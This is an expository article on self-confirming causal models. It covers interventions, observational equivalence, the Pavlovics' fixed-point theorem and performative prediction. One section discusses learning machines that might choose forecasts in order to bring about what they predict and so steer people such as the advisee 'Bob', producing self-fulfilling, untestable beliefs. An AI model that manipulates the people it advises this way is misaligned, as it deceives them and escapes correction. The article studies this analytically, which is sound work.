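# Self-confirming causal models: how learning agents settle on false beliefs their data never contradict

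## Causal models, interventions and what data can contradict

A self-confirming causal model is a belief about causes and effects whose predictions match all the data an agent gets by acting on it. The belief may be true, but if it is false, nothing the agent observes gives it a reason to change its mind. Game theorists have studied versions of this problem since the late 1980s, and computer scientists and economists who work on causal reasoning later took it up.

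The problem arises because a learner that acts selects its own data. Unlike a weather station, which records whatever weather comes, a patient sees the results of only the remedies she tries, and she tries the ones she already believes in. Even an agent that keeps experimenting can stay wrong forever. The explanation depends largely on what it takes for data to contradict a causal model, which requires a little notation to describe.

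### Graphs, equations and do(X=x)

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how, in enough detail to predict what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. It also has implications for what would have happened if things had gone differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains.

A causal model is usually drawn as a graph, with a dot for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. In the survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X may change the distribution of Y while everything else stays fixed. The arrows may not form a cycle, but the graph can still represent feedback if each variable has a date. For example, income this year affects consumption next year, which affects income the year after. Dated variables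 can also represent a learning agent. Its belief today influences its action today, the action influences the data, and the data influence its belief tomorrow.

Structural equations specify the strengths of causal effects, which a graph leaves out. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) builds a model from four parts: background variables that the model does not explain, observed variables, a function for each observed variable that sets its value from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each equation works as an assignment. "Y := f(X, U)" means that X and the background factor U determine Y, and we cannot rearrange the equation to compute an effect of Y on X.

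An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On paper this takes one deletion. Pearl strikes out the function for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves every other function alone. If M is the original model and Mₓ the altered one, then

P_M(y | do(x)) = P_Mₓ(y).

Intervening on X removes all arrows into X from the graph and leaves the arrows out of it in place. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, compares this to surgery.

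The notation distinguishes two quantities. P(y | x) describes Y in the cases where X happened to equal x, while P(y | do(x)) describes Y in the cases where somebody set X to x. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) stresses that the second quantity is the one that matters for choosing an action. For example, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees is good evidence of a fever, but holding the thermometer over a candle until it reads 39 does not cause a fever.

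In practice, intervening on X means separating it from its usual causes, which is harder than deleting an equation from a model. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of the American draft lottery, which decided by chance who served in the military and so broke the usual link between service and social background. The lottery was a free intervention, meaning one that is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, including the beliefs of whoever intervenes. An agent's ordinary choices often don't meet this condition.

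### One table, two directions

Suppose a woman keeps a record of 100 nights. X=1 means that she used her phone in bed, and Y=1 that she slept badly.

| | Slept badly (Y=1) | Slept well (Y=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (X=1) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No phone (X=0) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Treat these as exact long-run frequencies, so that sampling error plays no part. Phone and bad sleep clearly go together. One explanation, model A, is that the phone keeps her awake (X→Y). She picks it up on half of all nights, and she sleeps badly on 60% of phone nights and 20% of the others. In equations, with U₁ and U₂ two independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

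X := 1 if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
Y := 1 if U₂ < 0.2 + 0.4X, otherwise 0

The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the top left cell and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the cell below it, as in the table.

Model B has the arrow the other way (Y→X): she reaches for the phone because she cannot sleep. She sleeps badly on 40% of nights whatever she does. On bad nights she picks up the phone three times in four, and on good nights one time in three:

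Y := 1 if U₂ < 0.4, otherwise 0
X := 1 if U₁ < 1/3 + (5/12)Y, otherwise 0

The top left cell is now 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the one beside it is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20. The table is exactly the same as before. This is true for any two variables because a joint probability factors both ways: P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) = P(y)P(x | y).

Two models are observationally equivalent when they give the same joint distribution over everything observed while nobody intervenes. A and B are equivalent in this way, so no amount of further record-keeping would distinguish them. But they have different implications for what she should do, because the phone adds 40 percentage points to her risk of a bad night under A and nothing under B. In Pearl's terms, the effect is not identifiable, because models that satisfy all one's assumptions can give the same distribution of the data but different effects.

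An intervention can tell the two models apart. On nights picked by coin toss, she locks the phone in a drawer, which is do(X=0). Under A, the equation for sleep is unchanged, so setting X to 0 means she sleeps badly on 20% of those nights. Under B, the intervention deletes the equation for the phone, but sleep never depended on the phone, so the figure stays at 40%. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, treat the same two-variable case and reach the general result that passive data plus an intervention on either variable are enough to tell the two directions apart.

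A figure of 40% would rule out A but would not quite establish B. Stress might cause both the late scrolling and the bad sleep, without either causing the other, and then locking the phone away would also leave her sleep unchanged. She has to intervene on sleep to distinguish this hidden common cause from B, for example by setting an alarm for three in the morning on randomly chosen nights. B predicts a phone in her hand on 75% of those nights, while the stress explanation predicts the usual 50%. Because of hidden common causes, Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that the amount of data alone cannot answer causal questions. Answering them requires either prior knowledge of which models are plausible or a different kind of data, such as data from interventions.

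With three or more variables, passive data can rule out some structures. Ambuehl and colleagues compare a chain (C→M→E), a fork (one cause with two effects) and a collider (two separate causes of one effect). In the chain and the fork, the two outer variables are correlated until one holds the middle one fixed. In the collider, they are uncorrelated until one holds the middle one fixed. For example, academic ability and parental wealth may be unrelated in the population, but among students at a university that admits people for either, those with rich parents will tend to be less able. Passive data can therefore tell a collider from a chain, but not a chain from a fork. Graphs that no passive data can tell apart are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and the same colliders whose causes are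 not directly linked.

### What a policy leaves untested

An agent that can act has an advantage over one that can only watch, but how large an advantage depends on which actions it takes. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) defines an action as an intervention paired with a set of variables to observe afterwards. Watching without interfering also counts as an action, with an empty intervention.

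This suggests a notion of equivalence that fits the agent's situation better than the purely observational one. For a policy π, let A(π) be the set of actions that π takes with probability above zero. Models M and N are equivalent relative to π when

P_M(o | a) = P_N(o | a) for every action a in A(π) and every possible observation o.

In words, the two models give the same distribution of observations under every action the agent takes, but they may differ on actions it doesn't take.

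Two more models show how this works in the example. In model C, the phone and sleep are unrelated, and 40% of nights are bad. In model D, the phone raises the share of bad nights from 40% to 90%. The last two columns show the share of bad nights that each model predicts under each intervention.

| Model | Ordinary nights | do(X=0): phone locked away | do(X=1): phone compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
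| A: phone spoils sleep | fits the record | 20% | 60% |
| B: bad sleep leads to phone | fits the record | 40% | 40% |
| C: no connection | does not fit | 40% | 40% |
| D: phone ruins sleep | does not fit | 40% | 90% |

Suppose B is true and the woman locks her phone away every night from the start, so she has no record of ordinary nights. She finds that 40% of her nights are bad, which rules out A but not B, C or D. If she believes D, she has an excellent reason to keep locking the phone away, and as long as she does, she will never learn that D is false. If she instead tossed a coin each evening to choose between locking the phone away and half an hour of compulsory scrolling, she would rule out D within weeks. She still couldn't tell B from C, because they disagree about how sleep affects phone use, and the coin would now determine her phone use. Data from some ordinary nights would rule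 out C.

Every action in A(π) adds a condition that two models must meet to count as equivalent. So if a broad policy includes all the actions of a narrow one, any two models that are equivalent under the broad policy are also equivalent under the narrow one, and usually other pairs are too. Hauser and Bühlmann prove a version of this for causal graphs, provided that each variable is left alone in at least one experiment, a condition that matches what happened with model C. The same holds for what the agent chooses to observe. As Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019) write in *Causality and deceit*, "The less we observe, the less we distinguish".

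All this assumes that the agent's actions are free interventions. Suppose the woman locks her phone away only on evenings when she already feels calm. She will sleep well on those nights for reasons unrelated to locking the phone away, and model A, which is false, may seem well supported. She believes that she has performed do(X=0), but she has only observed X=0 on a selected set of nights.

The definition doesn't require her to keep to a narrow policy either. She could explore, that is, choose an action for what it will teach her and not only for its immediate payoff. But if she believes D, she expects one night of exploration to more than double her risk of lying awake, and if she is certain of D, she expects to learn nothing from it.

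### Three cases under one name

The woman who believes D has made an off-path error, a false belief about what would follow from an action she never takes. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this error with an imaginary tribe that prays before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. Since the tribe has never skipped the prayer, it has only seen mornings on which its model and the true one make the same prediction.

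A self-fulfilling model is different, because its predictions come true when people believe it or act on it. Pavlovic and Pavlovic give the example of early Facebook, which had to persuade people that many of their friends were already members. This was untrue at first, but it became true because many people believed it and joined. The belief helps cause what it describes, so there is no fixed truth for it to be equivalent to, and it may no longer be false by the end.

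An agent can also take a wrong causal structure for granted, fit it to its data and never check the structure itself. The main source for this case is the economist Spiegler's *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016). In one of Spiegler's examples, retold by Ambuehl and colleagues, a person mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause, and so takes a supplement that masks the symptom and does nothing for the disease. Her own records may well contradict her belief, since supplement and disease are unrelated in them, but she never makes the comparison. The praying tribe's records, by contrast, contain nothing that contradicts its belief.

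Writers use "self-confirming" for more than one of these cases. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, the game theorists Levine and Fudenberg (1993) apply it to players whose beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play but may be wrong about what would happen elsewhere, which is the off-path case. Pavlovic and Pavlovic apply it to a model that steers a process until the process confirms the model. This is closer to self-fulfilment, though they also speak of self-deception. The difference matters because a theorem about beliefs that become true when acted on does not show that false beliefs survive.

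Four positions follow from these distinctions. Pavlovic and Pavlovic hold that every process that depends on its own model has self-confirming models, and they offer a fixed-point theorem as proof. Halpern and colleagues, whose steady states are closely related to Levine and Fudenberg's equilibrium, attribute lasting error to the actions an agent never tries. Spiegler attributes it to the causal structure through which the agent interprets its data. Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues are more hopeful. Hauser and Bühlmann report that from 2005 on this group worked out how to choose interventions that completely identify the causal model behind a given set of variables, provided the experimenter is free to carry them out.

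## The proof that a self-confirming causal model always exists

An experimenter who wants to know whether X causes Y has to change X, and one cause of the decision to change it is the hypothesis that made the experiment seem worth doing. If experimenters are part of the world, their causal models are therefore among the causes at work in it. Pavlovic and Pavlovic built their 2019 proof on this observation.

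Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist at the University of Hawaii, and his co-author Temra Pavlovic came to the subject from computer security. They wanted to know whether artificial reasoners could defend people against campaigns that plant false causal beliefs. One of their illustrations is a magician's version of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a steel ball hits one end of a row and another flies off the far end. In the magician's version, the far ball sometimes stays put and sometimes jumps before anything hits it. A student who watches long enough works out that the magician controls the balls, and then has to ask what controls the magician.

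### Processes that depend on a model

What people believe about many ordinary processes affects how they turn out. A patient's confidence in a drug adds to its effect (the placebo effect), and a patient's fear of it can do harm (the nocebo effect). Macbeth murders the king because of a prophecy. Pavlovic (2024), in *Language processing*, a set of course notes on language models, adds that even a perfectly rational Macbeth would be in danger, since the king might hear of the prophecy and kill him first. Another example is Facebook's early recruitment of members.

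Beliefs can also undermine themselves. If customers believe that a restaurant is too busy on Fridays, it may be empty on Fridays, and if word gets around, they will all come back. In quantum mechanics, the choice of what to measure also helps determine which states the measured system can end up in, so the paper counts the experimenter's model among the causes of every quantum process.

Let Ω be the collection of all causal models that can be written in some modelling language, and let q be a process whose inputs are a model ω from Ω and an ordinary cause a. The question is when there is a model Γ such that q does what Γ predicts once Γ is in use.

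In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to tell each patient either "you will recover" or "you will stay ill". Three patients in ten recover whatever they hear, two in ten stay ill whatever they hear, and for the other five the forecast comes true because they believe it. If the model gives the good forecast to a share r of patients at random, the share who recover is 0.3 + 0.5r. If 90% get the good forecast, only 75% recover, and if 20% get it, 40% recover. The two shares are equal at r = 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A model with r = 0.6 is therefore self-confirming, because the clinic's records will match the overall recovery rate it predicts for as long as the clinic uses it.

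Here, one line of algebra is enough to find the self-confirming model. Pavlovic and Pavlovic prove that if the modelling language satisfies three axioms, such a model exists for every process that takes a model as an input, including processes for which nobody could write an equation.

### Boxes, strings and three axioms

The proof represents causal processes as string diagrams, which hide the details of a model and show only how its parts connect. Each box is a causal process. The strings entering it from below are the kinds of event that act as causes, the strings leaving it at the top are the kinds of event that result, and time runs upwards. For example, one box represents a university course. Its inputs are the hardness of the course, the student's work and the student's activity in class, and its outputs are a grade report and a reference letter. Inside are two smaller boxes, an exam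 process and a reference process, with a string that carries the student's record from one to the other. The proof uses only the outsides of boxes, so it applies to Bayesian networks (graphs with probabilities attached), random processes and any other language that satisfies the axioms.

Some inputs are parameters, which act as settings. The authors' example is the school where a course takes place. The same school always gives the same process, whereas the same amount of work may earn different grades on different occasions. The authors call setting a parameter by a fixed rule "steering". For example, a list of each teacher's school turns a process that depends on the school into one that depends on the teacher.

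The three axioms are:

1. Every causal model predicts exactly one causal process, with the same parameters as the model.
2. Every causal process has a model whose predictions are indistinguishable from it. There may be several.
3. If we steer a model, we get a model of the process steered in the same way.

Axiom I is a requirement of soundness. Given any model, we would recognise the process it describes if we saw it.

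Axiom II is the strongest of the three and the most open to objection. It claims much less than that we can explain everything, because two processes count as "indistinguishable", written ≈, when we cannot tell them apart using the observations made so far. The woman with the phone had two models that fitted her hundred nights perfectly, and either would satisfy the axiom as long as she only kept records. The axiom also does not guarantee that a model is easy to find.

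Axiom III is a coherence condition. For example, someone who has a model of how grades depend on the school and a list of which school each teacher works at already has a model of how grades depend on the teacher.

### The construction of Γ

Write ⟦ω⟧(a) for the effect that model ω predicts from cause a. The effect may be random, in which case ⟦ω⟧(a) is random too.

The construction begins with a single process that can run any model. By Axiom I, a family of models gives a family of processes with the same parameters. Applying this to the family of all models in Ω, with each model serving as its own label, gives one process with two inputs, a model ω and a cause a. Axiom III ensures that setting the first input to a particular model gives that model's predictions, so the output is ⟦ω⟧(a) for every ω. The paper calls this process universal testing and suggests that it is a very high-level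 picture of scientific practice, in which hypotheses go in and predictions come out.

The same language also contains models of processes with two causes, x and a. Universal testing for these produces ⟦ω⟧(x, a). We are free to treat ω and x as settings and a as the only remaining cause, and Axiom II then supplies a model for each choice of settings. This is the partial model Ξ (the Greek letter xi), and it satisfies

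⟦ω⟧(x, a) ≈ ⟦Ξ(ω, x)⟧(a).

Ξ(ω, x) is what remains of ω once x is fixed. If ω describes how grades depend on the subject and on the student's work, then Ξ(ω, statistics) describes how grades in statistics depend on work.

The setting x can itself be a model, including ω. Ξ(ω, ω) is called a self-model, and it predicts what follows from a when ω's other input is ω itself.

Now take any process q that depends on the model in use, and supply it with self-models. For each ω and a, the result is q(Ξ(ω, ω), a). This is a process with two causes, ω and a, so by Axiom II it has a model, which we can call G:

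⟦G⟧(ω, a) ≈ q(Ξ(ω, ω), a).

The statement holds for every model ω, and G is a model. Putting G in place of ω gives

⟦G⟧(G, a) ≈ q(Ξ(G, G), a).

By the defining property of Ξ, the left-hand side is also indistinguishable from ⟦Ξ(G, G)⟧(a). So if we define Γ = Ξ(G, G), then

q(Γ, a) ≈ ⟦Γ⟧(a).

When q runs with Γ as the model in use, its results are indistinguishable from Γ's predictions. The proof assumes only that q takes a model as an input. According to the paper, the same scheme can also produce self-refuting models, under some further conditions, if the outputs of q are reinterpreted.

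### A program that receives its own text

The step in which G takes itself as an input can look like sleight of hand. An English sentence does the same thing in the open:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes down the instruction itself. The half outside the quotation marks stands for G as a model, and the half inside stands for G as an input. Joining an instruction to a quoted text corresponds to Ξ, so the whole line has the form Ξ(G, G).

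A quine is a program that prints its own text. It has to contain a shorter part from which it rebuilds the whole. As Pavlovic (2022) points out in *Programs as Diagrams*, a program of the form "print Q" is longer than Q, so it can't print all of itself. A program that can rebuild its own text can also do other things with it. Pavlovic's next example is a virus, which performs some task and also outputs two copies of itself.

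Γ is a program of this kind. It rebuilds its own text, passes the text to a simulation of q, and reports what the simulation gives. Its report is therefore a report of what happens when Γ is in use. In the clinic, Γ makes a forecast by simulating a patient who is about to hear a forecast from Γ. In three runs out of ten the simulated patient recovers regardless, in two the patient stays ill regardless, and in the other five the result depends on what Γ forecasts, so Γ has to start a fresh run of itself. The chance that it ends up forecasting recovery is

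0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 + … = 0.6,

which is the answer that the algebra gave. The chance that it runs forever is zero.

The construction gives no forecast for the restaurant if customers always do the opposite of what the forecast implies. To simulate the customers, Γ needs its own forecast, so it starts another run of itself, which starts another, and so on without end. (Forecasting "busy" at random on half of all Fridays would be self-confirming here, but this construction doesn't find that forecast.) Pavlovic treats the logical version, a truth value that equals its own negation. Neither "true" nor "false" satisfies this condition, so the fixed point is a computation that never returns an answer, and he shows that any system of programs rich enough for the construction must contain such computations. The 2019 theory accommodates them by allowing a process to produce no outcome with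 some probability.

Logicians have long known this construction. In his second recursion theorem (1938), the American logician Stephen Kleene proved that for every computation g that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program Γ that does exactly what g does when g receives the text of Γ. Pavlovic and Yahia prove the theorem with string diagrams in *Monoidal computer III* (2017). Their fixed program is Γ = [G, G], where the brackets mean giving a program part of its input in advance, and this is the same construction as Ξ. The 2019 proof is in effect their proof with causal models in place of programs and indistinguishability in place of equality.

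Kleene's construction also extends to several programs. Pavlovic shows, following the logician Raymond Smullyan, that if each of n computations depends on the texts of n programs, there are n programs that each perform one of the computations using the texts of all n. Applied to causal models, this result would cover rival forecasters whose forecasts affect one another.

A related but more general result is the fixed-point theorem that William Lawvere published in 1969. If the members of some collection D can describe every function from D to another collection B, then every function f from B to B has a fixed point, meaning a value that f leaves unchanged. The proof uses the function that takes each d in D to f(d applied to d). Some member c of D describes this function, so c applied to c equals f(c applied to c), which makes c applied to c a fixed point of f. The theorem also implies that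 some collections of functions cannot be fully described. Negation leaves neither "yes" nor "no" unchanged, so the members of a collection can never describe all the yes-or-no functions on that collection. Axiom II corresponds to Lawvere's assumption, since under it models can describe every process, including processes that take models as inputs.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing world

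In the 2019 theorem, the model affects the process, but the process has no memory. *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023) adds a state of the world that changes as events unfold. It also moves from causal models to explanations in general. These are written in a universal language, which can describe every process in the theory, including the interpretation of the language itself.

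The Pavlovics start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent theory leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted if it can encode its own statements and proofs and a computer could list its axioms. Scientists and logicians can add axioms so that the theory proves more and more true statements, and Alan Turing wrote a thesis about towers of such extensions. The Pavlovics are interested in the reverse process, in which people start from a false statement and change other things until it is true. Their example is an estate agent who makes an untrue claim to close a deal, confident of finding further claims that will make the first one true.

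The paper contains two constructions. The first, Proposition 5.1, produces self-explanations. Let t be a process whose result depends on the current explanation, the state x and an input a. Then there is a rule E that assigns an explanation E(x) to every state x, such that

t(E(x), x, a) = ⟦E(x)⟧(a).

This is the 2019 result with the state included. In each state, at least one causal model is confirmed when its own influence is taken into account.

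The second construction, Proposition 6.1, concerns a process q that changes the state. From state x and input a, it produces a new state x′ and an output b. The proposition provides a rule E such that

⟦E(x)⟧(a) = (E(x′), b).

So the explanation in force at x correctly predicts the output and which explanation will be in force at the next state. That explanation does the same, and so on without end. Because the state may be hidden, the explanation doesn't have to match it directly. A prediction of the next state counts as correct if it matches the explanation that belongs to that state.

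The proof again constructs a program that uses its own text. Let Q be a program that takes a text, a state x and an input a. It runs q to obtain x′ and b, reports b, and then prints the text it received with that text's two blanks filled in with the text itself and x′. Let E(x) be Q with its blanks filled in with the text of Q and x. When E(x) runs, it reports b and prints Q with its blanks filled in with the text of Q and x′, which is E(x′).

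*From incompleteness of static theories to completeness of dynamic beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023), the slides for a conference talk on the paper, sketches an example with a social network. Let x measure how widely the network is used, from 0 to 1. The network is more useful when more people are on it, but fewer people are then left to recruit, so the slides set its value at x(1 − x). The owner's strategy is to advertise while the price is at or above this value and to start making money once the price is below it. At a price of 0.15, an owner with x = 0.1 would advertise, since the value is only 0.09, and an owner with x = 0.3 would start making money, since the value is 0.21. As the advertising changes what people believe, x changes, and the strategy already specifies what to do at the new x.

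The authors describe explanations of the second kind as testable but unfalsifiable. By testable they mean that an explanation makes definite predictions, which someone can compare with what happens. An explanation is falsifiable if such a comparison could show it to be wrong. They write that science requires both properties, while religion explains all future observations. They also say that a theory in their framework may be "consistent but wrong".

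They have tried the constructions only on toy examples and acknowledge that they "may be just toying with logic."

### Learning machines that predict their own effects

The 2023 paper suggests that bots, as fast learners, might acquire beliefs of this kind by updating, in addition to any false beliefs they absorb from their training data. The slides offer this as a tentative explanation of why bots produce falsehoods and why those falsehoods persist.

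Pavlovic explains the mechanism in a part of the 2024 course notes that he calls a sketch of preliminary ideas. In his account, a learner adjusts a model until its predictions are close to the data, much as a programmer adjusts a program until it does what it should. A trained model can also leave one of its inputs open, to be filled in later, so learning machines have a counterpart of Ξ.

His example has a learning machine called Uriel and a man called Bob, who consults Uriel about what to do and believes the answers. Uriel first learns a self-model s, which predicts Uriel's own outputs and has two open inputs. It then learns a model β of how Bob behaves when the advice he gets is s(x, x), for any x. The model that it finally gives to Bob is

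b = s(β, β).

Bob acts on b and behaves approximately as b predicts. In the full version, β and b also depend on Bob's latest input. The table compares the three versions.

| | Causal models, 2019 | Programs, 2022 | Learning machines, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs any model | universal testing | program interpreter | the learner, Uriel |
| Model applied to itself | Ξ(ω, ω) | [x]x | s(x, x) |
| Model of the process that receives it | G | G | β |
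| Fixed point | Ξ(G, G) | [G]G | s(β, β) |
| Kind of agreement | indistinguishable | equal | approximately equal |

Pavlovic argues that a learner whose predictions affect what it is predicting must account for those effects to predict well. But a learner that can foresee those effects can also choose predictions to bring them about. He expects learning machines to produce self-fulfilling prophecies and theories that pass every test, as people already do, but more methodically. His human example is religions that attribute any contrary evidence to demons or to a test of faith. He also notes that machines may end up learning from themselves by accident, as their outputs fill the text people train them on.

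### The conclusion about subjectivity

At the end of the 2019 paper, the authors write that if self-confirmation implies subjectivity, their results suggest that all causal cognition, human or artificial, is inescapably subjective "as soon as models cannot be eliminated as causal factors". The proof does not show whether an investigator can eliminate them. In the abstract, they say more loosely that self-confirming models lead to self-deception (a word that others might dispute) and "seem to preclude a royal road to objectivity".

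They find the conclusion worrying if scientific theories have to be falsifiable, since models and processes can be steered to support each other and to absorb new evidence. But they also suggest that, because the axioms are so mild, the theorem might instead show that logic and structure alone are not enough to understand causal cognition. Neither author claims to be equipped to place the result within psychology or the social sciences, but they write that researchers in those fields should test it empirically.

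## What the existence proof does and does not establish

The Pavlovics' theorem covers every process that takes a model as an input, even one that seems built to make forecasts fail. We can test this with a model that consists of a single number. Suppose that every Monday a newspaper announces the probability r that the town's petrol stations will run dry by the weekend, and let f(r) be the actual probability once people have read the announcement. The announcement is self-confirming if f(r) = r, which means that r is a fixed point of f.

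### Three reactions to a forecast

Drivers may react gradually, with more of them filling their tanks the more alarming the forecast is:

f(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r.

A forecast of 0.9 is then too high, since the actual probability is 0.74, and a forecast of 0.1 is too low, since the actual probability is 0.26. Only a forecast of 0.5 matches the actual probability.

In what we can call the tipping reaction, drivers ignore any forecast below 0.5 and rush to the pumps at 0.5 or above:

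f(r) = 0.1 if r < 0.5, and 0.9 if r ≥ 0.5.

Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both come true. The newspaper could print either one every week and have an excellent record.

In the rescue reaction, petrol really is scarce, but the government sends extra tankers whenever the forecast reaches 0.5:

f(r) = 0.9 if r < 0.5, and 0.1 if r ≥ 0.5.

Now no forecast comes true. Forecasts below 0.5 are too low, and forecasts of 0.5 or higher are too high. The smallest error is 0.4, for a forecast of exactly 0.5. Real institutions do react to cut-offs. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

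### What Axiom II requires

The rescue reaction looks like a counterexample to the theorem. Let q be the process that takes a model as input and produces a shortage with probability f(r), where r is the probability the model assigns to a shortage. According to the theorem, there is a model Γ whose predictions are indistinguishable from what q does when Γ is in use. But if Γ assigns probability r to a shortage, this means f(r) = r, which is impossible.

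Since the proof is valid, one of its assumptions must fail. If every process always produces an outcome, and indistinguishable processes have equal probabilities, then no collection of processes that contains q can satisfy all three axioms. Axiom II, which supplies a model for every process, is the natural one to give up, because some processes react to models in such a way that no model fits them. This follows directly from the axioms and is not a published objection, although Lawvere's theorem uses the same kind of argument.

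Pavlovic and Pavlovic avoid the contradiction by allowing processes to produce no outcome. If the restaurant's customers always defy the forecast, Γ never produces one, and a process that has to run Γ to get its forecast never produces an outcome either. For processes like this one, the theorem guarantees that the two agree, but not that Γ will produce a forecast.

The other way to avoid the problem is to define "indistinguishable" coarsely. For 0.5 to count as self-confirming in the rescue reaction, the definition would have to treat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 as indistinguishable. But ten weeks of records would usually be enough to tell them apart, since an event with probability 0.1 happens at most twice in ten trials 93% of the time, compared with about 5% for an event with probability 0.5.

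The Pavlovics' explanation of Axiom II suggests the coarse reading, because it requires a model to match only the observations made so far. This makes the axiom easy to accept but weakens the theorem correspondingly, since Γ then matches the process only on those observations, and using Γ will produce new ones. The proof also chains two approximate matches, so their errors can add up. If "indistinguishable" means "within five percentage points", Γ could be off by ten.

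There is a good reply on the Pavlovics' behalf, which also does not come from the literature. The rescue reaction jumps at exactly 0.5, so the government has to know r exactly. It does if the newspaper prints the number. But suppose it can only run the newspaper's model and see what comes out. It runs the model n times, where n is odd, and sends tankers if most runs predict a shortage. The probability of a shortage is then

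0.9 − 0.8 × P(most runs predict a shortage).

At r = 0.5 this is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so a fixed point exists however large n is. Γ itself would still fail to find it, because it would have to run itself n times before answering. A process that learns about a model from a fixed number of runs responds smoothly to small changes in r, which makes its response much easier to forecast.

### The 1954 argument and continuity

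Economists had met this problem long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economic activity it described. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the formal reply to two 1954 papers, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon.

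Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. They concluded that a correct public prediction exists, despite its effects, if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the prediction, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

For a single probability r, the proof uses the difference f(r) − r. Because f(r) is also a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 0 when r = 0 and at most 0 when r = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some r from 0 to 1, which means f(r) = r. For predictions of several quantities, both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

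Simon applied the argument to elections, where polls can create a bandwagon effect (voters join the leader) or an underdog effect (voters desert the leader). Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers her share by a quarter of a point. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, she will get only 57.5%. A correct public forecast still exists, at 58%, but it differs from the 60% that would be correct if the pollster kept it private.

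Continuity guarantees a fixed point but isn't necessary for one, since the tipping reaction jumps at 0.5 and still has two. The rescue reaction shows that a discontinuous reaction can also have none. The 1954 argument requires a continuous reaction and always gives a definite number. The Pavlovics' theorem doesn't require continuity, but it does require a language that can describe every process, and the model it guarantees may never produce an output.

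Economists have published several objections to the 1954 argument. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to forecast correctly, forecasters would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe them. A correct forecast could therefore exist without anyone finding it. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, in which the market price settles at equilibrium if the public forecast is perfect but never reaches it if the forecast is slightly off.

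Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Jordan's result does not carry over to the Pavlovics' theorem, because silence or coarse matching can always satisfy it. Palacio-Vera's objection still applies, since the Pavlovics build Γ from G, a model of how the process responds to self-models, and anyone who lacks G cannot carry out the construction.

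### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers encountered the problem in practice. Acting on a model's predictions often changes the data, and the company using the model then retrains it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this loop mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their opening example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

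Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when somebody puts that model to use. In causal terms, D(θ) is what follows from the intervention of setting the model to θ. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data from D. There are then two ways for a model to be good:

- θ is *stable* if no other available model has a lower risk on the data that θ itself produces, D(θ).
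- θ is *optimal* if Risk(θ, D(θ)) is as low as possible, where we judge each model on the data that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between stable and optimal values of a model's parameter, θ. A visible feature X is either 1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

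Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its predictions are exaggerated, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A learner that optimizes only for accuracy and accounts for its own influence on the coin would abandon the self-confirming model.

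Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict the belief that it is the best model available. Anyone can check for stability by retraining the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. There is no such check for optimality, because current data generally contain no information about how other models would perform if deployed. According to a more recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general.

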